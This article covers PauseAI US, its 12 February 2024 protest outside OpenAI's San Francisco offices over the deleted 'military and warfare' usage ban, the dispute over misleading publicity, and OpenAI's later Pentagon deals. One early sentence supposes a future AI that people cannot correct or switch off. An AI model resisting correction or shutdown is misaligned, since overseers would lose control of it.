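# PauseAI US protests outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices

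## The group, the company and the policy change behind the protest

PauseAI US is a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence until it is safe to continue. It has demonstrated outside the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its best documented protest there was on 12 February 2024, a month after OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from the rules for its customers.

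OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated aim is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits everyone, and its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some researchers fear such systems because no one yet knows how to give them reliable aims, and because people may be unable to correct or switch off a machine more capable than they are. Some people in the industry share this fear. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that a researcher at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had warned that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. On PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson*, the host cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, of a 25% chance that AI dooms humanity. Both figures are personal judgements, and there is no agreed way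 to check them.

### Holly Elmore and the two PauseAIs

Holly Elmore founded and leads PauseAI US. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and once worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an Inside View interview from shortly before the February protest, she said she had heard about AI risk for a decade through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers. She took up the subject only in April 2023. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and polls then showed wide public support for regulation. Elmore concluded that people in AI safety were wrong in their long-held assumption that the public would not grasp the issue. She found few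 colleagues willing to act on that conclusion and started organising.

Her group is separate from the international PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, calls PauseAI US "a separate organization", and the international body's own documents support this. PauseAI leaves national strategy to its national groups, which typically have their own legal entities. Da Rui and Fournes warn readers of their fundraising and strategy essay, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that PauseAI US has "a different leadership team and approach".

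PauseAI says that PauseAI US registered as a California nonprofit corporation on 24 January 2024, nineteen days before the protest. The Dutch foundation behind the international campaign dates from 13 February 2024, the day after the protest, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. The shared name has made it less clear who deserves credit for the protest. PauseAI's *About Us* lists it among the international movement's milestones, although Elmore and a local co-organiser ran it.

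In 2026 the international PauseAI announced that it "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US. Readers quoted passages of the announcement in the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Those passages give attacks on people's character as the reason, and treat such attacks as a breach of the movement's commitment to nonviolence. Some of the readers welcomed the break. Others, including people who disliked Elmore's style, thought it absurd to class criticism of character with violence.

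### What PauseAI US asks for

The group's profile on Idealist, a directory of nonprofits, is titled *PauseAI US* and calls for "a pause on frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed". Frontier here means the most capable systems of the day. On The Inside View, Elmore said she wants an indefinite, global halt to the development of AI more advanced than what already exists, which in practice means halting training runs that use significantly more resources than earlier ones. Ideally, an international treaty modeled on nuclear non-proliferation would impose the halt. Her Future of Life Institute entry, *Holly Elmore*, adds the political condition that development resume only under "representative oversight".

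"Indefinite" means that the pause has no set end date. It would last until researchers learned how to make powerful systems safe. Elmore accepts that they might find this impossible, in which case she thinks people should try not to build such systems. She argues that humans owe their position among other species to their intelligence, so building something more intelligent without knowing how to control it is reckless even if it doesn't cause human extinction.

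Some people who share Elmore's worry would prefer a "surgical" pause, one that begins only when AI is capable enough for safety researchers to learn the most from it. Elmore calls this unworkable. To time the pause, governments would have to know what level of capability is dangerous, and anyone who knew that would already have solved much of the safety problem. Legislation is also slow, so campaigners have to ask for a pause years ahead. An early pause also leaves a safety margin, because if someone broke the rules with a stock of spare chips, the resulting system would probably still fall short of the dangerous level.

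A harder objection is that chips and training methods might keep improving during a pause while no one was allowed to use them at full scale, so that the first model trained afterwards would leap far beyond anything researchers had studied. Elmore replied that chipmakers would have much less reason to expand if their largest customers could no longer train frontier models. Her reply addresses the hardware better than the methods. She conceded that algorithms would keep improving to some extent, so regulators would have to tighten any limit on computing power over time. She called this the most serious technical objection to a pause.

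A listener asked whether the United States should stop if China did not. Elmore thought it should, arguing that the country in the lead has to show willingness before others will follow, and that a rival's refusal to stop does not make one's own system any safer. She acknowledged that an American pause would not be enough, because other countries could carry on.

She privately ranks the lesser measures she would welcome, including a cap on computing power at about the level of GPT-4 and a licensing system for hardware. She seldom mentions them in public because people conclude that the compromise is what she wants.

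### The protests of 2023

The first protest announced for OpenAI's offices predates PauseAI US by eight months. In *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), the organisers invited people to the company's then headquarters at 3180 18th Street from 1 p.m. on 20 May 2023. They expressed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and staff, and argued that the leading company was in the best position to support a pause. They also called the picket the first protest in history about AI safety, although PauseAI's list of past protests includes one at Google DeepMind in London that began a day earlier. The list includes the San Francisco picket but gives no attendance figure, and the announcement shows only what was planned, so it is unknown how many people came or whether they stayed for three days.

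Elmore's first protest was on 29 September 2023 at Meta's building in San Francisco. The protesters wanted Meta to stop releasing large language models that anyone could download and modify. Her interviewer recalled about ten people handing out flyers, but Elmore said there were 25. No independent count is available. PauseAI lists a San Francisco protest on that date with the note "not officially PauseAI".

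On 21 October 2023 Elmore organised the San Francisco part of an international protest held in seven places. The protesters urged the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to focus on safety and resist pressure to promote industry. In San Francisco they met in a park and wore orange shirts. Elmore did not say how many people attended that day.

Press interest in Elmore's two autumn protests shaped her plans for the third. Journalists had shown so much interest in the Meta protest that she could barely cope. She prepared for the same in October, but there was less interest. She thought a crowd outside a company's building made a story anyone could follow, with activists on one side and a firm on the other, while a crowd in a Californian park addressing a summit in England did not. She also suspected that many reporters already had things they wanted to write about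 Meta. She admitted that novelty might explain the difference just as well, since the Meta protest had been among the first of its kind in the country. Two protests are too few to show which explanation is right. She still chose a company for her third protest, and picked OpenAI because it led the field.

Elmore had first planned a general protest outside OpenAI's offices. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Elmore wanted to use the episode, but she could not work out what had happened, so she had little to say about it. The change to the usage policy was a simpler subject.

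### The ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its publicly available services. Until 10 January 2024, it prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On that day, OpenAI published a rewritten policy that omitted the words "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and it kept the development or use of weapons as an example.

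Two days later, the news site The Intercept made the deletion public in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), which quoted both versions of the policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of the policy before and after the change. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI wrote in the entry for 10 January 2024 that it had made the rules "clearer" and added guidance for particular services, but the entry does not mention the military.

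A spokesperson, Niko Felix, at first gave The Intercept the same explanation, writing that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He confirmed that the military, like everyone else, could not use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. He declined to say whether the rule against harm excluded all military use. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, he said that some national security uses fitted OpenAI's mission and that the company had changed the policy partly so that it could discuss them.

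How much the deletion mattered depends on the military work that is neither combat nor office work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept she thought the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, saw a shift from a plain ban to a test of legality, and much of what armies do is legal. The Intercept observed that none of OpenAI's products could plausibly kill anyone directly, though they could write code or process orders for an institution that does. The old ban may also have been weaker than it looked, since OpenAI would not tell the same publication in 2023 whether it would enforce it.

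Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave the fullest account of the company's work with the Pentagon to reporters at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), OpenAI was developing tools for open-source cybersecurity software with the Defense Department. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to produce software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with the competition, which DARPA had announced in 2023, when OpenAI's old ban was still in place. OpenAI had also held initial talks with the US government about ways to prevent suicide among veterans. Makanju said that what had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" had led many people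 to think such projects were not allowed. OpenAI kept its bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people.

By mid-January, OpenAI had openly dropped its general ban on military users. The projects it named were defensive or medical, and neither Makanju nor Felix described any work on weapons. Critics could reasonably worry that the new wording might lead to such work, but they had no evidence that it had done so yet.

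### Usage policy and charter

The usage policy and the charter are separate documents. In the charter, OpenAI states its purpose and promises, among other things, to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The charter has no clause about military clients. The usage policy governs customers, and OpenAI revises it often. Its changelog has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. The January 2024 deletion did not change the charter.

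The distinction matters because a company that removed a promise from its founding principles would be breaking its word to the public and to employees who had joined because of it, while loosening rules for customers is more ordinary, even when the subject is war. Elmore nevertheless said in her interview that OpenAI had changed its "charter", and the same mistake in the protest's publicity later led to an accusation that she had misled people. Journalists also used different names for the document, and Bloomberg reported that the words had been deleted from OpenAI's "terms of service".

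OpenAI's rules for customers also leave open what it may agree with a particular government agency. Under the version of the usage policy in force since 20 November 2026, customers need OpenAI's review and approval to use its services for national security or intelligence purposes, and the company may exempt chosen partners from certain restrictions, case by case. The policy still prohibits the development, procurement and use of weapons.

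## The protest of 12 February 2024: demands, turnout and coverage

Elmore scheduled a general protest at OpenAI about six weeks ahead, and it gained a theme when OpenAI deleted its ban on military use. Her interview with The Inside View and the organisers' public announcement describe her plans. The main source for the event itself is VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed both organisers.

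### The big ask and the small ask

Elmore gives each protest two demands. The "big ask" is always to pause AI, and the "small ask" is a limited, topical request that the company could grant without shutting down its main business. On The Inside View she called small asks performative, because she knew the company would refuse. They made her look reasonable to people around her, but in her experience they had never brought in a recruit or caught anyone's attention through a newspaper article.

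When the host asked what lesser outcome she would accept from OpenAI, she had no answer ready. She suggested more accountability over the charter, then a promise not to work on weapons, but then remembered OpenAI had already made one. A listener, Max, proposed that OpenAI roll back its involvement with the Pentagon, and she immediately adopted the idea.

Max had also given a reason to object to the Pentagon work even if it was limited to cybersecurity. He was concerned that OpenAI had expanded its military work unexpectedly, and that the next expansion would be easier if nobody pushed back. Elmore thought the protesters could make their point without proving exactly what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon. She said the military client would go at the top of the press release, but it was not her main reason for protesting.

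The organizer wanted this protest to be easy to join and easy to repeat. She thought she had been wrong to tie past protests closely to the news and write extensive documentation for each. This time people could come without a briefing, bring homemade signs, and go for drinks afterwards. Those who cared more about the failed attempt to remove Altman could put that on their signs. She expected the protest to look less unified than the press release. Attendance at her events had also plateaued, so she was looking for ways to get more out of a small crowd.

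### An appeal to employees

Elmore chose a start of about 4:30 p.m. so that protesters could speak to employees as they left work. She planned a tongue-in-cheek use of "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which staff had posted on Twitter to support Altman during the November 2023 crisis. Protesters would use the line to tell staff that if this was no longer their OpenAI, they could leave, or stay and agitate from within. Elmore believed that employees had once voted to affirm a rule against military work and that many had joined on that understanding. She gave no source for the vote, and the charter, which she said contained the rule, has no such clause.

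Elmore also hoped to make working at OpenAI less respectable. Employees had a supportive workplace, a great deal of money and interesting problems, and everybody thought they were heroes. Protesters might reduce that admiration, even though they could do nothing about the pay. Elmore said she knew people at OpenAI who would never have accepted their jobs if there had been a social stigma. She thought that even one person standing outside the office for long enough might do some good.

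Her host, Michaël Trazzi, who later organised marches in San Francisco in 2026, doubted that stigma would work. He said the entire world had been watching OpenAI in November, and as far as he could tell, the staff came out of it more convinced that the board's caution was holding them back. He thought a protest might just make them angrier. Even with hundreds of people outside the building, he added, employees could look at Twitter, see everyone mocking the protesters, and feel they were winning.

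Elmore replied that staff had seemed hurt by the reaction to them online, and that this suggested they wanted to be "the good guys". She did not expect her disapproval to outweigh a job that people loved, but thought it might affect marginal cases. She conceded that her volunteers, many of them older people from outside the technology industry, were not the best people to apply this sort of pressure. Her acquaintances in AI safety might do it better, she said, but many leaders of that community worked for the companies.

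Stigma could also backfire, because it would probably most affect employees who already worried about the dangers of AI, and OpenAI might lose them and keep the others. Elmore was willing to accept this because she thought OpenAI's safety staff were not pursuing a strategy that could make AI safe, so little would be lost if they left. Someone with a higher opinion of their work would have good reason to oppose the tactic.

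### What the organisers demanded

Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco* contains the organisers' announcement, which Elmore had corrected after confusing the usage policy with the charter. The announcement invited people to OpenAI's headquarters from 4:30 to 6 p.m. and listed Elmore as the contact for PauseAI US and Sam Kirchner as the contact for a group called No AGI. It also listed a British protest at 4 p.m. GMT, with the location still undecided. VentureBeat described only the San Francisco protest.

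The organisers put their biggest demand first. They wrote that OpenAI was trying to build an AI smarter than humans, that hundreds of scientists had warned this could end humanity, and that over 33,000 people had signed the open letter of 2023. That letter called for a pause of at least six months, so signing it did not mean supporting Elmore's indefinite halt.

The organisers then cited two of Altman's remarks. He had told Time that developers should hit the brakes if models were improving in ways "we don't fully understand", and he had told the Financial Times that predicting what models would be able to do was a "fun guessing game" for his employees. The organisers concluded that OpenAI did not understand how its models improved and that, by Altman's own standard, it should stop now. This inference is loose, because engineers may know why a larger model performs better overall and still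 be unable to predict which particular skills it will acquire. But such surprises are a reason for caution when the skills could be dangerous.

Under a second heading, the organisers demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. They argued that a company whose ethical and safety boundaries could be "revised out of convenience" could not be trusted. They used this argument to connect their smaller demand to their larger one, reasoning that if OpenAI would drop a limit on military use when it became inconvenient, it might also drop a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe. The argument doesn't depend on the Pentagon projects being harmful, but it assumes that OpenAI dropped the ban for convenience and that a rule for customers counts as one of the company's own ethical boundaries. Critics of the protest's publicity soon attacked the second assumption.

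The announcement ended with what Kirchner called "the Psychological Threat". He argued that many people find meaning in their work and do not want an AGI to do it for them, even if the AGI never harms anyone. To support this, the organisers misquoted the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. They wrote that AGI outperforms humans at "all" economically valuable work, where the charter says "most", which made OpenAI's stated goal sound more sweeping than it was.

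### Outside the office

The protest took place on a Monday evening, as employees were leaving for the day. VentureBeat reported that "dozens" of people gathered outside the headquarters and pleaded with engineers to quit their work on advanced AI systems. The timing and the appeal to staff matched Elmore's plan. VentureBeat did not mention her other suggestion, that employees could stay and agitate from within.

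The turnout is known only as "dozens", which could mean 25 people, Elmore's count for the Meta protest, or several times that number. It is therefore impossible to say whether the military issue helped her get past the plateau she had described, but it did draw some people. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, a post accusing Elmore of misleading the public, Mikhail Samin (2024) wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they had seen the announcement and wanted to speak out against military uses of AI. ("EA" stands for effective altruist.) Samin took part in the protest and thought it had gone "mostly well", despite his complaint about the publicity.

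PauseAI US described its part in the protest in November 2025, after police had received a report that Kirchner was threatening OpenAI employees. In a statement that circulated with a WIRED report on the threat, the group wrote that it had been the primary organiser of the 2024 protest, at OpenAI's Mission campus, and had kept it lawful and nonviolent. It said that at its protests it vets signs, turns away any with violent imagery such as blood, and assigns a volunteer to make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk. The group had an obvious reason to distance itself from Kirchner by then, but Samin's account supports its statement on one small point, since he asked Elmore to approve his sign the day before the protest and she did.

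Elmore told VentureBeat she would be "so happy" if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military, which seemed to her an important boundary. She argued that AI companies need external regulation because they cannot be relied on to govern themselves. Her main example was that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, and in November it turned out that it could not. She saw the same pattern in the usage policy, and asked what the point of such policies was if they did not restrict OpenAI.

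The board did fire Altman, but it could not keep him out. Elmore's example was still a good one, because OpenAI had presented the board's power as a safeguard and it failed the first time it was used. It was a stronger example than the usage policy, which OpenAI had always been free to revise. But it is hard to reconcile with her appeal to employees to restrain the company, since they had helped defeat the board when it tried to do so.

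VentureBeat's report is good evidence of the protesters' presence and demands. It contains no interview with an employee, so it does not show whether anyone leaving the building stopped to talk or had second thoughts about working there. Elmore cared most about whether people might one day turn down jobs at OpenAI, which would have been even harder for a reporter to observe.

### How the two groups differed

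The differences VentureBeat described between PauseAI and No AGI were about their goals, although it wrote that the groups shared a goal and differed in their methods. Elmore would accept AGI once it was safe, while Kirchner did not want anyone to build it. He preferred research into whole brain emulation (reproducing a human brain's workings in a computer) because he thought it would keep human thought "at the forefront of intelligence".

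Kirchner objected to AGI even if it worked as intended, so better safety research would not have satisfied him. He thought AGI would do everything for everyone, and that people would no longer need jobs and would lose much of the meaning in their lives. Elmore also worried about jobs, and had told The Inside View that mass unemployment would itself cause suffering and could make society unstable just as it was deciding how to handle powerful AI. But she wanted a pause partly to preserve the chance of a better future with safe AGI, while Kirchner did not think such a future would be better.

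Both groups wanted OpenAI to stop, so an employee walking past would have had little reason to notice their disagreement. It would matter a great deal to a government drafting a law, because Elmore's proposal would require legislators to decide what evidence of safety could end the pause, while Kirchner's would need no such test.

The groups' methods later diverged. Before the protest, Elmore had ruled out disruption and violence for PauseAI, which she wanted the public to trust. She did not oppose all publicity stunts. She thought the animal rights group PETA had shifted people's views on the treatment of animals even while annoying them, and she could imagine a more radical AI group doing the same. Kirchner, who according to Fortune (2026) had once been involved in Pause AI, co-founded Stop AI later in 2024 and adopted more confrontational tactics.

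### Press coverage

PauseAI's *Press Materials & Media Coverage* lists six headlines about the February protest. Four mention the military or the Pentagon, and none contains the word "pause". Bloomberg's was "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work", and the technology site ReadWrite opened its headline with "Stop working with Pentagon". VentureBeat gave military AI and AGI equal prominence. In NewsBytes's headline protesters "surround" the office, and in Futurism's they "swarm" it, which makes the crowd sound bigger than "dozens" would suggest.

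Elmore had believed that most onlookers would only ever learn about the big ask, and she had never known a small ask to win press attention. At this protest, though, much of the headline material came from the small ask. But that may not be why reporters took an interest, since OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world.

Some articles differed in emphasis from the headlines. VentureBeat began with the protesters' opposition to advanced AI and described the policy change as only part of the reason for the event. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* went further and called AGI the protesters' main concern, with military work second.

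The Decoder credited VentureBeat for its information about the groups, so the two articles are not independent accounts. The Decoder's photograph came from a different PauseAI demonstration, according to the caption. It also attributed the demand for external regulation to both groups, but in VentureBeat only Elmore called for it.

JobsNHire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT* (2024) followed VentureBeat's report almost paragraph by paragraph and added mistakes. VentureBeat had misspelled Kirchner's name as "Kirchener", and JobsNHire changed this to "Kitchener". JobsNHire also misread a date that VentureBeat had inserted into a quotation from the announcement, which made it seem that the organisers had announced their demands on the day of the protest. Its statement that dozens of people attended repeats VentureBeat's estimate and is not independent evidence of turnout.

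VentureBeat and JobsNHire reported that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client but did not explain what the work was. The Decoder added that the projects reportedly concerned cybersecurity, the detail readers most needed to judge the small ask and one Bloomberg had published four weeks earlier. None of the three articles includes a comment from OpenAI about the protest or mentions asking for one.

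The military theme also stayed in the press longest. In March 2026, after OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Defense Department, Frank Landymore described the 2024 protest as an earlier reaction to the company's military work in his Futurism article *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense*. He mentioned the dozens of activists near the entrance, the deleted ban on military use and the Pentagon projects, but not the demand for a pause.

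## The dispute over whether the publicity was misleading

The organisers' first publicity for the protest falsely said that OpenAI had changed its charter. They corrected it before the event, and the quarrel that followed was mostly about the corrected text. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two people who quarrelled, Elmore and Mikhail Samin. Samin took part in the protest and criticised its publicity on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. He and Elmore had been on friendly terms, and she had helped him with the text of a website about an AI moratorium, but she had blocked him by the time he published his criticism.

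### The charter error

On The Inside View, Elmore said the protest would be about OpenAI changing its charter to remove "the part about not working with militaries". The host, Michaël Trazzi, asked whether she was sure OpenAI would create technology for the Pentagon. She did not know what OpenAI's relationship with the Pentagon was, and thought it might only involve supplying ChatGPT. Trazzi said he would feel odd accusing people of something he could not establish. Elmore asked whether campaigners should wait until they knew for sure, when OpenAI "strategically" prevented them from knowing.

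That fairly answers a demand for certainty, since campaigners who wait for a company to disclose everything may wait forever, but it does not excuse leaving out what the company has already disclosed. Max, the listener who wanted Elmore to resist even small steps, told her in the same conversation that OpenAI would in theory be providing cybersecurity tools and still ruled out weaponry. Elmore had said a few minutes earlier that she had not yet written the documentation for the protest, so she heard about the cybersecurity work in time to include it.

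She later explained the charter error in a statement that Samin printed under his post. While drafting the press release, she had quoted the real charter, and she then began calling the usage policy a charter too. Her proofreaders did not notice. She made the same mistake aloud in several places and half convinced herself that OpenAI had violated its guiding document. When she discovered the error, she was horrified that she could have slandered the company. She spent hours looking for places where she had made the claim and people who might have repeated it. She told the protesters that changing a usage policy was "a lot less bad" than changing a charter, and the corrected announcement included a note acknowledging the earlier wording.

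Samin accepted this account and called the error honest. He objected to what remained after the correction.

### Samin's objections

In the corrected announcement, the organisers wrote that OpenAI had deleted language forbidding uses with a high chance of causing harm, such as "military and warfare", and that Time had "then" reported, a week later, that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client. The organisers did not mention that the known projects were cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Samin argued that readers would conclude that OpenAI had changed its rules in order to work on military applications of AI.

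Samin proposed that any protest announcement should pass a test, which is that people become more willing to attend as they learn more about the situation. He thought this one failed. A housemate of his no longer wanted to go after a short conversation about the details, and three participants he spoke to the day after the protest were surprised to hear what the Pentagon work was. They told him they would happily have come to a general protest about OpenAI's recklessness, so the military theme was probably not decisive for them. It mattered more to the three or four pro-Palestinian activists, who feared that OpenAI's work might be helping Israel. Samin wrote that they "possibly" would have stayed away if they had known the facts, but he did not report asking them.

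He also argued that the usage policy covered OpenAI's publicly available services, so even the old version would not have stopped the company from signing a separate agreement with the Pentagon, including one to develop weapons. If he was right, deleting the ban removed no obstacle to such an agreement, and the organisers had no basis for suggesting that OpenAI had dropped an ethical boundary to win a client. The dates give this argument some support, since DARPA had announced the cybersecurity competition while the old ban was still in place.

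But Samin also wrote that OpenAI had changed the policy mostly to make it more readable. The company had already said that it wanted to be able to discuss national security uses too, which gave readers reason to see the deletion as a step towards military work. Samin may well have been right that the old rule did not bind the company itself.

Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, made a related point in the comments on Samin's post. He wrote that terms of service are promises users make to a company, so a company that changes them has not broken a promise. He gave the example that LessWrong might ask users not to send too many automated requests, but it makes exceptions for search engines and has never promised to keep the rule. He thought Elmore was still treating the usage policy as a commitment that OpenAI had abandoned.

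Habryka had been to an earlier Pause AI protest but stayed away from this one. Besides objecting to the wording, he saw little reason to think that work with the military made human extinction more likely, and he did not want organisers to count his presence as support for an unrelated cause. A small, topical demand can attract people who oppose military AI, but his absence shows that it can also put off people who only want a pause.

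### The warning in January

Samin's most serious allegation was that Elmore had known about the problem. He quoted messages he had sent her on 31 January, twelve days before the protest, saying that "taking the Pentagon as a client" sounded to him like helping with offensives and might mislead people without the context. He suggested she write instead that OpenAI said it was collaborating with DARPA on cybersecurity, that nobody outside the company knew whether it was working on weapons, and that its governance would not prevent it from doing so. By his account, she asked how she could anticipate such misunderstandings and said she would not say anything technically false.

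Elmore remembered their dealings differently. She wrote that Samin had argued with her protest plans for months, and that a few weeks before the event she had told him she had made her decisions and did not need more of his input. Samin searched their messages, found no such message, and accused her of stating a falsehood. The closest he found was a message of 6 February, in which she wrote that he had a lot of opinions and she would be happy to see him organise his own protests. Lucie Philippon, another commenter, suggested that Elmore had tried to tell Samin to stop and he had not understood. Samin replied that he would bet up to $20,000, at odds of 99 to 1, that she was wrong on the facts.

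Samin offered to let a third party read the whole exchange. Without such a reading, the quoted messages are the best evidence available, but he chose which ones to quote. They make it very likely that he raised the missing context with her in time, but they cannot establish how she understood him.

### Elmore's replies

Elmore denied intending to mislead. She wrote that she had been worried about a future in which OpenAI worked with the military on weapons, and that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door" for more involvement. She also said that a campaigner cannot keep adding text as people do on LessWrong. She thought it would confuse readers to add that this contract might be benign when she objected to OpenAI crossing the boundary at all.

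She partly conceded when a commenter called Jason set out his objections without discussing her motives. He said that if he knew almost nothing about AI safety, received a flyer with the organisers' text, and later found out what the Pentagon work was, he would feel that the flyer had been "significantly misleading" and would be unlikely to listen to the organisation again. He partly blamed the word "Then" for suggesting a connection between the new client and the harmful uses in the previous sentence. His argument did not depend on the difference between a charter and a usage policy.

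Jason also thought misleading publicity was poor strategy, because people who conclude that both sides are spinning the facts usually do nothing, and inaction favours the more powerful side, in this case the AI companies.

Elmore answered that she had perhaps suffered from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how a subject looks to someone unfamiliar with it. She had not expected people to assume that the work involved combat or weapons, and her proofreaders knew the issue too well to warn her. She conceded to Habryka that she had written parts of the text assuming that OpenAI was being hypocritical. She said she should have removed them once she realised that only the usage policy had changed, but she had been rushing to fix the one wrong word.

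Her explanations are not fully consistent. If the misreading had never occurred to her, she would have had no reason to weigh the extra detail against the space it took up. Yet she also wrote that she had understood Samin to be asking for more detail and had disagreed with him. Both can be true if she thought he was defending the cybersecurity work as harmless, as she described his argument, and so missed his point about what readers would believe. A busy organiser could easily make that mistake, but she still left the detail out after being asked to include it.

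### False, misleading or deceptive

Much of the thread was about whether to call the publicity false, misleading or deceptive. A misleading statement can be true in every part and still leave readers believing something untrue, and it is deceptive if the writer intends that result. The claim about the charter was false, while the corrected account of the Pentagon work was misleading. Anyone can check the second judgement without trusting either party, by comparing the announcement with what OpenAI had told reporters in January. Elmore's concession to Jason strengthens that judgement because it went against her own interest.

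Nobody has shown that the text was deceptive. Jason declined to use the word because it implied a judgement about the writer's state of mind, and he asked Samin to replace it with "misleading". Samin refused, saying that the effective altruism community as a whole had acted deceptively, whatever any one member intended, though he also thought Elmore might have understood the effect of her words and accepted it. Another commenter objected that readers would inevitably take "deceptive" as an accusation against a person.

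Samin grew more suspicious as the argument went on. He had left Elmore's name out of the original post and added it after she commented. He later edited several replies to say he now thought she had known the message was misleading. He also changed the post's title to accuse "an EA" of using deceptive messaging "to advance her project". These edits show how his opinion changed during a bitter exchange, but they add little evidence beyond the January messages.

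Samin wanted the community to develop ways of stopping such publicity before it went out. A commenter called JWS thought the affair was overblown and asked whether Samin expected a central body to scan every press release. A commenter who did legal work made the more practical suggestion of showing drafts to people outside the field and asking whether an opponent could reply with one true sentence that would make reasonable readers feel misled. OpenAI could easily have done so by saying that its Pentagon project was open-source cybersecurity.

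### OpenAI's military work after the protest

Elmore and Max had both predicted that OpenAI's military work would grow. Within ten months, on 4 December 2024, the company announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes weapons and military software. In their joint press release, Anduril (2024) and OpenAI said they would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defence systems to protect American and allied personnel from drones and other aerial attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), they planned to train the models on Anduril's data so that the systems could "detect, assess and respond to" threats in real time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into the defence sector. The systems had a defensive purpose, but unlike the cybersecurity tools of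 early 2024, they were for use in combat.

OpenAI next won a contract with the Pentagon itself. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes a $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) announced the contract the same day, citing administrative work, health care for service members and their families, and "proactive cyber defense". It did not mention warfighting, the part most likely to alarm people, whereas Samin had accused the protest's organisers of leaving out the harmless part of the Pentagon work.

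The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department initially committed just under $2 million. The total was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, according to *HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts, and the end date had been extended by a year to June 2027. The prototypes mattered more than this sum suggests, because they became the basis for the AI tools now running on the military's classified networks, Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. He had obtained more than 400 pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit.

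OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 announcement that every use under the contract had to comply with its usage policies. This weakens Samin's argument that the policy had no bearing on separate agreements. But it does not prove that the old ban would have blocked such a contract, because OpenAI could have rewritten the policy, as it did in 2024, or granted an exception.

The largest expansion came on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified systems. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic, which wanted guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman defended the agreement but admitted the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Protesters returned to the company's headquarters within days.

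OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three prohibited military uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language that OpenAI published is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes", a legal test like the one Heidy Khlaaf saw replace a plain ban in January 2024. It prohibits the technology from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

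OpenAI argued that other safeguards would close this gap. It said its models would run only in the cloud, while fully autonomous weapons would need models on the device itself, and that it would operate its own safety systems with cleared staff involved. It also maintained that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force at the time, so later changes would not loosen the limits. On 2 March it published additional terms against the intentional surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Dario Amodei, who ran the rival company that had just lost the Pentagon's business, called OpenAI's guardrails "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in a leaked memo quoted in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

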